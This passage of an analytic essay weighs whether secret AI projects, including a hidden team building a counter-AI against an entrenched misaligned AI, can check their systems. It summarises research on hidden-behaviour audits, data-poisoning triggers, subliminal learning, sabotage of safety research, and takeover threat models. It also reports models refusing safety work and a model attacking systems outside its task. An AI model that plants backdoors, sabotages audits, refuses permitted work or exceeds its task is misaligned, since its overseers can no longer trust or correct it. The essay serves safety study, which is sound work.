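A sealed team could copy part of this arrangement by keeping two or three members out of the development work and letting them investigate whatever they liked. These members would still depend on the same leaders and run the same risks as the rest of the team, so they would not be outsiders. But they would have less reason to defend the system than the people who built it.

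### How much do extra reviewers help?

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish the safety case for their most advanced models and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study them. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for misalignment.

Suppose each reviewer has a probability *p* of noticing a certain flaw, and *n* reviewers work independently. Suppose there is also a probability *u* that nobody can see the flaw with existing methods. The chance that someone finds it is:

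(1 − *u*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

If each reviewer's chance of finding a visible flaw, *p*, is 2 per cent, 30 reviewers have a 45 per cent chance of finding it. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that nobody can see the flaw, their chance falls to 36 per cent. Under the same assumptions, 300 reviewers would have almost an 80 per cent chance, and adding more could not raise it above 80 per cent. A hidden team of a dozen would have about a 17 per cent chance.

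These inputs are invented, and a real team could do better or worse. If reviewers with full access and a good knowledge of the system each had a 10 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, five of them would do nearly as well as 30 reviewers with a 2 per cent chance each. A small team of experts could therefore partly make up for its size.

But the reviewers would probably not be independent. People who have worked together for years tend to read the same papers and trust the same tests. If they all rely on the model's written reasoning, they will all miss any flaw that never appears there, and *u* is higher for this team than for the world. Outsiders help most when they bring a different method, as the UK AISI did.

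### Less time to look

AI companies have shortened safety testing when in a hurry. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days, when they had previously had months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, which could explain some of the reduction. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

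Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. It found very little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and the model's evaluation awareness was high. In the reviewer calculation, if haste halves each person's chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that 30 reviewers find it falls from 36 to 21 per cent.

Companies can also slow down. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI made Astra pass alignment tests before staff could use it internally, and restricted its use at first. It also paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until the work complied. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September.

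A hidden project could also pause briefly, but a few weeks might be long enough only to repair a known fault, not to develop a new way of finding hidden goals.

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, later one of the three Hugging Face investigators, published his personal estimates of the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, given different amounts of time and political will. He put the risk at about 7 per cent if a strong international agreement allowed about ten years of slower development and heavy investment in safety. His estimate rose to about 20 per cent if the leading company used a lead of some months to work on safety without much help from governments, and to about 45 per cent if the company did not take the problem very seriously and only a small group of its employees worked on it.

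These are one expert's judgements, not measurements. The scenarios also differ in how much effort people make and how well they cooperate, so we can't attribute the whole difference to time. A hidden team might be far more committed to safety than the company in the worst of the three scenarios, but it would have only about a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years at the 3 per cent monthly risk of discovery used earlier.

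### Could AI replace the outsiders?

A hidden team short of people might use AI systems to audit its AI, do alignment research and invent better tests.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI auditor can find hidden behaviour. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The agent counted as successful if any guess was right.

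With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent, but it helped much less with the models that were hardest to audit. Interpretability tools improved results for some models and worsened them for others. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, much as the blue team had ignored its probes.

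The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer systems would probably do better. Repeating the audit would also help with some behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. A team that ran the audit many times on its own AI would probably get the right answer at some point, but it would have to decide which of several hundred guesses to believe without the known answers that Sheshadri and colleagues had.

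Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same things. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic, where the AI systems that evaluated a new Claude model came largely from the same family. If they all agree, it may be because they share an assumption. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the auditing model cannot see a flaw, even a million copies of it cannot raise the chance of finding the flaw above 50 per cent. The problem would be worse if the auditor shared the hidden goal and had a reason not to report it.

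People would also have to check the auditors' work. Wijk and colleagues had a few days to examine over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The researchers could question OpenAI's staff and ask for more data when something looked incomplete. Kokotajlo expects that AI research will sometimes reach conclusions that the people in charge find absurd or inconvenient. Those people would then have to choose between accepting the conclusion and retraining the AI until it stopped stating it.

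A hidden team could reduce these problems by using open-weight models from several developers as auditors, since they are less likely to miss the same faults than copies of one model. It could also practise beforehand on the public models from AuditBench and the sandbagging experiment, hiding the answers from some of its members and counting how many faults they find. This would help the team estimate how often it misses faults planted by others, though its own AI might have a kind of fault that nobody has thought to plant.

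## When can secrecy make AI development safer?

A small, sealed team would struggle to check its own AI, but publishing everything would also be dangerous. If a careful developer learned how to build a very powerful AI before anyone knew how to control one, publishing the method would let less careful developers build one too.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights and for methods that make models more capable. It is harder to justify for a project's progress, because hiding progress helps only if rivals would react badly to the news. Hiding safety research from people who could correct it is hardest to justify.

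### Why a careful leader might hide its methods

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that openness would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them can build systems nearly as good as the best ones.

A close race is dangerous if developers can do some of the safety work only when the AI is nearly finished. Bostrom imagines control measures that take six months to design, install and test on a working system. A developer a year ahead could do this work and keep its lead, but one only a month ahead would lose it, perhaps to a team that skipped the work. Safety measures that make an AI less useful, for instance by slowing it down a hundred times, present the same problem.

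Secrecy may also keep small, reckless groups from succeeding. In a simple model by Bostrom, building the AI takes several key ideas, and a group has to find all of them itself if nobody publishes. Suppose there are five ideas and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each, and so a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five (0.1^5). Ten researchers working together would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding each idea (1 − 0.9^10), and about a 12 per cent chance of finding them all. Closed research therefore strongly favours large groups, which makes the world safer only if they are more careful than small ones.

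Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wants much stricter secrecy. His 2017 document *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* lists what an AGI project would need, including closure, which means keeping ideas and code within a trusted group, and operational security, which means preventing theft. A project with adequate closure shares information only with the members who need it, and everyone on the project agrees with the policy. A project with adequate security runs its code on computers with no outside connection, and even a major government could not easily steal the code unnoticed.

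Yudkowsky expects that for at least a year, the project would not yet be able to safely use its AI to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. He also thinks that leaked ideas could let someone build an uncontrollable AI with a tenth of the labour. If he is right, one leak could undo all of the project's safety work.

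His other criteria are trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard alignment is, and enough resources to stay about two years ahead of everyone else. He considers the understanding of alignment the hardest to obtain, and he knew of no project that met all six criteria. By his standards, then, secrecy protects a project that is already careful but can't substitute for that care.

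### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a mathematical model to ask whether rivals are safer knowing about each other's progress. It has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
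- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 know neither their own capability nor each other's, neither benefits from cutting corners. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. Winning is worth *s*, which is at most 1, so this raises the team's expected payoff by at most ε/2. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

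If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2. A weak team has little to lose by cutting safety, since it would probably not win anyway. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so the average risk is 1 − (4/3)/2, or one third.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more safety, the weaker team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The average risk rises to 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

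Knowing a rival's capability doesn't always make a team take more risk. Suppose the stronger team has a capability of 1.6. If it knows only its own capability, it accepts a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If it also knows that its rival is at 1.4, it accepts an 80 per cent risk because its lead is only 0.2. But if it learns that its rival is at 0.4, it can choose complete safety and still win. On average, the harm from discovering a close race outweighs the benefit from discovering an easy one.

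The following table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two more cases, with *µ* still at 2.

| Risk of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these examples, reducing enmity helps more than hiding progress. Two moderately hostile teams that can see each other's progress run a lower risk (23 per cent) than two bitter rivals that hide theirs (33 per cent). With five teams, hiding progress makes almost no difference. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so a team that hides its progress may increase the enmity that makes the race dangerous.

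The first column describes the least realistic case today. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was. Developers can now measure their own progress fairly well, so it is more useful to compare the other two columns.

### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states, and the leader's chance of winning is:

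1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two states' values of *c* − *s*, and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, about 65 per cent if *m* is 6, and about 99 per cent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

The earlier conclusion about information can reverse when luck matters more. In an example with high enmity (0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if *m* is above about 6, but safer at lower values, where luck matters more. As the role of luck grows, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, so states become more careful. Two close rivals that know each other's capabilities make this change faster than states that don't.

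Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical races to illustrate the model. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa's hidden nuclear programme provoked no race. But secrecy backfired with long-range missiles. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force without proving its claims, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

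Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that the effects can happen, but not how often they do. The missile build-up was also partly a race to produce more of a weapon both sides already had, which differs from a race to invent one.

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. It may become more decisive as developers learn what it takes to win. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. Once the uncertainty had shrunk, the US government spent far more on the bomb and kept the work secret. If AI follows the same pattern, hiding progress would be most useful near the end of the race.

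Bostrom considers a similar policy of publishing early results and keeping later work secret, since the early results would probably have spread by the end anyway. But a project that can become secretive whenever it likes cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and such a promise would give rivals less reason to put winning ahead of safety.

### Would rivals react, and would the leader slow down?

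Hiding progress can prevent a race only if rivals would have sped up had they known about it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a competitor. They paired participants in a game lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

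The experiment did not support the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance. Players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han found in a further analysis of 338 players that people were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more risks when they were behind.

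This finding gives some support to the fear of provoking rivals, although it came from an unplanned analysis and the players were not running AI companies. The experiment also counts against secrecy, because players became more likely to switch to safe moves after seeing their opponent play safely, and a developer that hides everything can't set that example. The experiment had no version with hidden moves, so we can't tell from it which effect would be larger.

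Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he feared that openness would cause an intense race that someone would win by cutting corners or by using AI to seize power. In his AI Futures Project essay, he says he now thinks this race is largely happening anyway. He expects rivals to work about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and he expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not.

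He also used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but now he thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse that power. He decided his view of openness had been too simple as well, because a company can tell the public a great deal without releasing its weights. He says he is not confident in these views.

Kokotajlo's argument depends on his claim that rivals already race as hard as they can, and he gives little evidence for it. The American response to Sputnik suggests that news of progress can make a rival work harder. Even if he is right, his is only an argument against hiding progress. A rival already working as hard as it could would still go faster with stolen weights or methods, and he still wants companies to guard their weights.

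Secrecy about methods could also make a rival less dangerous by keeping it behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models strategic competition between states, finds that a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The effect may reverse between bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier research in which a larger gap between such rivals increased the risk.

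The lead also has to be long enough for safety work, and the leader has to know about it. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, secrecy may preserve too little time for long safety projects. And if every developer hides its progress, the leader may not realise that it has time to slow down. In the two-team example, the team at 1.6 took a needless 20 per cent risk against a rival at 0.4 because it could not see how far ahead it was.

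Even a developer that knows it has a lead may not slow down. The United States began its bomb project largely because it feared a German one. In late 1944 American investigators in Europe found that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down, because the war against Japan gave it another reason to hurry. An AI company with a lead may likewise use it to earn higher profits or get further ahead.

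Even if a leader did slow down, its rivals might not believe it, because they could not see that it had. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses an economic model of firms developing a dangerous technology, and finds that when firms doubt their rivals' rationality, every equilibrium may involve a ruinous race. (In an equilibrium, no firm would do better by changing only its own plan.) Secrecy gives competitors less evidence to settle such doubts.

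### MIRI's unpublished research

MIRI once tried keeping its alignment research secret. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default research". Its researchers were working on what they called deconfusion, or learning to think clearly about questions still too muddled to answer. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), director Nate Soares wrote that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

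MIRI worried that a better understanding of AI might help others build more powerful systems. It also wanted its researchers to be free to pursue ideas without first considering whether publishing them would be dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's move to secrecy was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the work to keep it as the institute's main effort. MIRI later shifted from technical research towards policy and public outreach (MIRI, 2024).

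Clark got very little data, because this is a single case with no comparison. MIRI was a small group working on a problem that nobody else had solved, in public or in private. It had also adopted a new research programme shortly before the new policy. That programme may have been bound to fail even with outside critics, or critics might have spotted the trouble within months. Outsiders can't judge which, because they can't read most of the work.

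MIRI's secrecy policy may have succeeded in its main purpose, if MIRI found something dangerous and kept it from spreading. But other researchers know little about what MIRI tried, so they could spend years repeating it.

### Keeping some things secret and others open

Developers can publish some kinds of information and keep others secret. Bostrom thinks that openness about safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and that openness about a project's goals and leadership is generally good. He is less sure whether developers should be open about capabilities, because such openness helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

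Bostrom also suggests that outsiders may help safety research more than capability research. A developer soon finds out if its AI cannot do a task, but can mistakenly believe for a long time that the AI is safe. He allows that an unusually altruistic and careful group might do better without less conscientious outsiders, but warns that most groups will think of themselves as unusually altruistic whether they are or not.

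As a compromise, Kokotajlo proposes that companies keep the weights secret but publish the safety case and give outside researchers monitored access to the models. Companies would also publish the scores of their best internal models once these passed an agreed level, and let employees criticise the safety case publicly without needing approval. He thinks companies exaggerate the harm of this openness, because foreign governments already learn a lot by spying and a safety case would hardly help them build AI faster. A full description of the safeguards could still help a misaligned model evade them, so a company might show some details only to vetted outsiders.

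Vetted outsiders can also work inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. It is too early to judge these commitments by their results. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic that autumn suggests such evaluators could learn a great deal, but the public would still have to take much of their reasoning on trust.

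Bostrom suggests a trusted neutral body to monitor progress at different organisations. Evaluators who worked with several companies could play this role, which no single company can. They could tell the leader that it had time for more safety work without telling its rivals how it had got ahead. They would have to be careful in a close race, because learning that rivals were close behind could persuade the leader to cut corners.

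A leader could also offer some of its secrets in exchange for caution from a laggard. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader can make this offer only if it has kept some valuable discoveries secret, so some secrecy can help bring about cooperation.

The simplest arrangement is free discussion inside a closed group, like that among the senior scientists at Los Alamos. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's rule on compartmentalization, though a project could let its safety researchers see everything. Free discussion is the only one of these arrangements that a covert project could adopt without revealing itself.

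## Would a hidden project against an entrenched AI produce another misaligned system?

People secretly building a counter-AI would have to do without published safety cases and outside evaluators.

A hidden project against an entrenched AI would probably be more likely to produce a misaligned system than an ordinary secret project would. The builders would have fewer chances to find faults and stronger reasons to ignore them, and the entrenched AI might have tampered with their materials. They would also have some advantages, especially the option of building something much narrower than a general AI. Whether they should try would depend as much on how bad things already were as on how likely their AI was to be aligned.

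Nobody has run such a project, so there is no direct evidence. Experiments on current models are evidence about some of the ways training can go wrong. Weapons programmes and industrial accidents are only analogies, and any claim about what an entrenched AI would do is conjecture.

### Why the counter-AI might be misaligned

No one outside the project would check the builders' work. If the builders all held the same mistaken belief about how their model had learned its goals, they would design tests that a misaligned model could pass. The designers of Castle Bravo offer an analogy, since they all relied on the same mistake about lithium. There is also some evidence from AI itself. Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's own test, but the UK AISI later found it attacking systems outside its task.

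A hidden project would have little compute left for testing. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a small model to find out whether text about AI changes a model's behaviour. Each version took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so a team with ten of these chips would need about 11 months to train all four. A team that had enough compute for only one training run could not make such comparisons, so it might not know which of its choices had caused a fault. It also could not start again, so it would have to patch the model it had. A patch might remove the bad behaviour that the team had seen without changing the goal behind it.

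Fear of discovery would pressure the builders to use the AI before they had finished testing it, and any undiscovered faults would still be present when they did. The closest analogy is the R-16 rocket, whose managers had it repaired while its tanks were full because draining them would have taken weeks.

The builders might also get only one attempt. When an OpenAI model misbehaved in July 2026, staff paused access, added safeguards and tried again. A counter-AI strong enough to defeat the entrenched AI might be too strong for its makers to pause, and they would have had no chance to test it under real conditions before using it. Kokotajlo's list of ways to fail includes an AI that has the right goals but loses them when circumstances change. Winning would be a very large change, so the counter-AI might lose its goals afterward. This is conjecture, but the builders could not rule it out by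 testing the AI before it won.

### Compromised data and assistants

The builders of a counter-AI could not assume, as an ordinary secret project usually can, that no powerful adversary had tampered with their training data. Whether an entrenched AI would do this is conjecture, but there is evidence about whether such tampering could work.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes on text that included a few corrupted documents. With 250 such documents, every model produced gibberish after a particular phrase and behaved normally otherwise. For the largest model, which had 13 billion weights, these documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A hidden team therefore could not count on large amounts of clean text to dilute a few corrupted documents, and ordinary tests could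 miss the fault if they never included the phrase.

However, producing gibberish is much simpler than pursuing a hidden goal, and the experiments do not show that anyone could plant such a goal this way. A hundred documents were not enough, and further training on clean text weakened a similar fault.

Tice and colleagues tested a less targeted kind of influence. They added documents about misbehaving AIs, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text, and then asked the model to choose between aligned and misaligned actions in written scenarios. The share of misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 per cent on questions related to the documents and did not change on other questions. After the usual later training, this model chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model, although some other ways of adding the documents did have a lasting bad effect.

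Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, reducing misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent on related questions and from 40 to 6 per cent on others. Most of the benefit came from the last tenth of the initial training, so a team could get much of it without training a model from scratch. The method may therefore be more useful to the builders than to their enemy. But the models were small, and choosing the right answer in a written scenario is weak evidence of how a powerful AI would act.

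The builders might also be tempted to train their model on another AI's answers. In 2025 researchers reported that a model told to love cats could pass on the preference to a model trained on its lists of numbers, which never mentioned cats. If goals spread as easily, harmless-looking text from a misaligned AI would be dangerous to train on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also usually weakened when the model's instructions differed from those it had seen in training. This is reassuring for most developers, but a team short of chips has a good reason to use LoRA, because it needs less computing power.

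Avoiding outside data is also risky. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek and Di Gennaro (2026) repeatedly retrained a safe model on its own harmless answers while also giving it a harmless cue. The model became more misaligned with each round. A sealed team that had run out of trustworthy text might train its model in a similar way without realising the danger.

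A compromised AI assistant could be worse than compromised data because it could adapt its sabotage to the project. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a human expert played such an assistant, auditors could not reliably tell sabotaged safety research from honest work. If a hidden team relied on an assistant like this, the assistant could spoil an experiment that would have revealed misalignment, and the team might conclude that its AI was aligned.

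Other evidence suggests that ordinary assistants do not behave this way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic as simulated research assistants and found no sabotage. Two of the models often refused to help with safety research, for instance when it would reduce a model's autonomy, but refusals are easy to notice. The researchers warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it. The result gives a hidden team some reason to trust assistants it saved before the takeover, but not ones the entrenched AI could have altered since.

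### What would help the builders

The builders might have five advantages over an ordinary secret project. All five are largely conjecture, and each depends on something they might not have.

| Advantage | How it could help | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier alignment research | The team would not have to start from nothing | The team has genuine copies, and the methods work on its AI |
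| A failed system to learn from | It would show which training methods and tests let a misaligned AI through | Somebody kept records of how its developers trained and tested it |
| Staff who know the danger | They would take warning signs more seriously | They are not so desperate that any change looks better |
| No commercial pressure | No customers or investors would be waiting for a release | Fear of discovery does not hurry the team just as much |
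| A narrower tool | An AI with fewer abilities could do less damage if misaligned | A narrow tool is enough for the job |

The failed system could be especially informative. Its developers presumably tested it and believed it was safe enough to use, so a hidden team would know that passing those tests proves little. But the team might not know why the system failed. It might have seen the disaster but not the training records, like the Chernobyl trainee who could not read the log at Leningrad. It could also learn too narrow a lesson, and remove the fault that ruined the last AI while introducing another.

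Living through an AI takeover could make people more careful about building another AI, or more reckless. They would hardly need persuading that misalignment is real, but they might hate the entrenched AI so much that they would accept a risk they would once have thought insane.

A narrower tool seems the most promising of the five, because it would reduce the harm from misalignment even if the team could not detect it. Whether a tool could defeat a general AI is much less clear. That question is one of the few parts of this problem anyone has written about in detail.

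### What has anyone written about recovery?

Very few writers discuss what to do after people have lost control of an AI. Gruetzemacher (2026) says in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the literature deals almost entirely with alignment and prevention, and that most of the directly relevant work appeared within the preceding year.

Even the definition of loss of control is recent and unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described it as having "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". He bases his plan on the distinction between those two cases. If recovery would be extremely costly, people need a plan for containing the AI and then removing it. If recovery is impossible, he says that no response plan is needed and that the only useful work is making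 such a situation less likely beforehand. The builders of a counter-AI would be betting that recovery was still possible.

The fullest discussion of using AI against a rogue AI is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. Vermeer considers software that would multiply and use up the computing resources a rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find and delete the rogue AI. He describes both as narrow tools with little or no agency. But neither sounds very narrow, because the first would have to modify itself to survive and the second would have to beat an opponent that adapts.

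A hunter/killer AI must be capable enough to win and must also stay aligned or under human control. Vermeer thinks these requirements may be mutually exclusive, because safeguards could leave it unable to compete with an enemy that has none. Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI. Vermeer sees one possible way out if people could give their AI whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. But an entrenched AI would have more computing power than a hidden project, which would give the project's builders more reason to remove the safeguards.

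The two also disagree about when to use such an AI. Vermeer proposes using it both to stop a rogue AI from spreading and to destroy it. Gruetzemacher would use it mainly after the spread had been stopped, because it could not immediately cut the rogue AI off from power, networks and data centres. He warns that even if the counter-AI seemed to have won, the contained AI could have left dormant copies that restart when people become less vigilant.

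Their priorities differ too. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that AI tools are somewhat more promising than his other options but highly speculative. He therefore considers prevention most important. Gruetzemacher puts more hope in resilience, for example by giving people physical controls that can shut down energy systems and that no AI could override. Their views are not completely independent, because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

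Both writers assume that governments still function and that people can still act on a large scale. RAND's *Infinite Potential* makes the same assumption. It describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack. A hidden team would know who its enemy was, but would have no government to carry out its plan. None of these works explains how people who had already lost power could build an aligned rival AI.

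### When would an attempt be worth the risk?

A simple formula can organise the decision, though it cannot supply the numbers. The builders should make the attempt only if:

*q*[*pA* + (1 − *p*)*M*] + (1 − *q*)*F* > *S*

- *q* is the chance that the counter-AI wins.
- *p* is the chance that it is aligned, given that it wins.
- *A* is the value of an aligned winner.
- *M* is the value of a misaligned winner.
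- *F* is the value of a failed attempt.
- *S* is the value of making no attempt.

The left side is the average value of trying. If *q* = 0.3, *A* = 100, *M* = 0 and *F* = 5, it equals 30*p* + 3.5. If life under the entrenched AI is worth 10, *p* must exceed about 22 per cent. If it is worth 40, no value of *p* is high enough. The attempt would fail seven times out of ten and leave people with 5, so the average would be only 33.5 even if the new AI were certain to be aligned.

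The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | *p* needed if *S* = 10 | *p* needed if *S* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22% | Impossible |
| Chance of winning is 50% (*q* = 0.5) | 15% | 75% |
| Failure leaves people no worse off (*F* = *S*) | 10% | 40% |
| A new misaligned AI is no worse than the old one (*M* = *S*) | 13% | Impossible |
| An aligned winner is worth half as much (*A* = 50) | 43% | Impossible |

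All of these values are conjecture. Gruetzemacher says that a permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction and that outcomes would vary in severity, so *S* could be very low or fairly tolerable. Failure might be much worse than doing nothing. The short online answer *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* suggests that an AI might ignore people in remote places as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation. Building a rival AI would presumably provoke it at least as much as rebuilding would.

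The value of an aligned winner depends on whom it obeys. Some developers would want power for themselves, and an AI that gave it to them as they intended would still count as aligned. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* predicts that AI systems will have better values than the average human, but with enough uncertainty that AIs that seized power might have worse values than humans who did. So *M* need not be zero, and *A* could be far below 100.

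Here *p* is the share of winning counter-AIs that are aligned, which can differ from the share of all possible counter-AIs that are aligned. If Vermeer's worry about safeguards is right, misaligned ones would win more often. Suppose half of the AIs a team might build are aligned, and an aligned one has a 20 per cent chance of winning while a misaligned one has a 40 per cent chance. The overall chance of winning is still 30 per cent, but only a third of the winners are aligned (0.1 out of 0.3). Using a third instead of a half for *p* lowers the average value of trying from 18.5 to 13.5.

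Haste has a similar effect. A shorter project has less time to be discovered, which raises *q*, but less time to find and correct faults, which lowers *p*. A team that looked only at its chance of winning would therefore always choose the shorter project. Suppose the monthly risk of discovery is 3 per cent, as before, and a project that stays hidden has a 60 per cent chance of defeating the entrenched AI. A two-year project would then win about 29 per cent of the time, and a one-year project about 42 per cent. If the two-year project would have a 50 per cent chance of alignment, the one-year project is better only if its *p* is above about 36 per cent.

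By the same arithmetic, a narrow tool can be the better choice. A tool with a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of being aligned has an average value of 13.5, if an aligned tool's victory is also worth 100. A general AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of being aligned has an average value of 9.5, which is less than the value of doing nothing when *S* = 10.

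### What a sealed team could do for itself

A team that went ahead could still take some precautions without outside help. None would remove the risk, and the case for each rests partly on analogy.

The team could let its members discuss everything freely, as the senior scientists at Los Alamos did, so that the person who prepared the training data would hear about a strange test result. Members should also be able to report a fault without being blamed for the delay, because frightened staff may avoid giving bad news, as they did in the covert weapons programmes.

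If the team kept a separate group to look for faults, the group's members should work independently before comparing notes. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, individual auditors scored an average of 21.9 per cent for identifying what was wrong with the sabotaged research. Combining the best findings of all the auditors who had examined each project raised the score to 47 per cent. The higher score assumes that someone could tell which findings were correct, which a real team would find difficult. Human and AI auditors also noticed different faults, so the group would benefit from using both if it had AI systems it could trust.

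The team should also decide in advance what would make it stop. Gruetzemacher describes automatic "circuit breakers" that halt stock trading during a crash or shut down a reactor when its readings leave the safe range. If the mechanism fails, he wants the system to disconnect by default. A hidden team could similarly make "do not release" the default and require specific results before anyone could change it. For example, the separate group might have to find most of the faults that colleagues had deliberately planted in practice models. The team could also divide the means to release the AI among several people, so that no frightened leader could release it alone.

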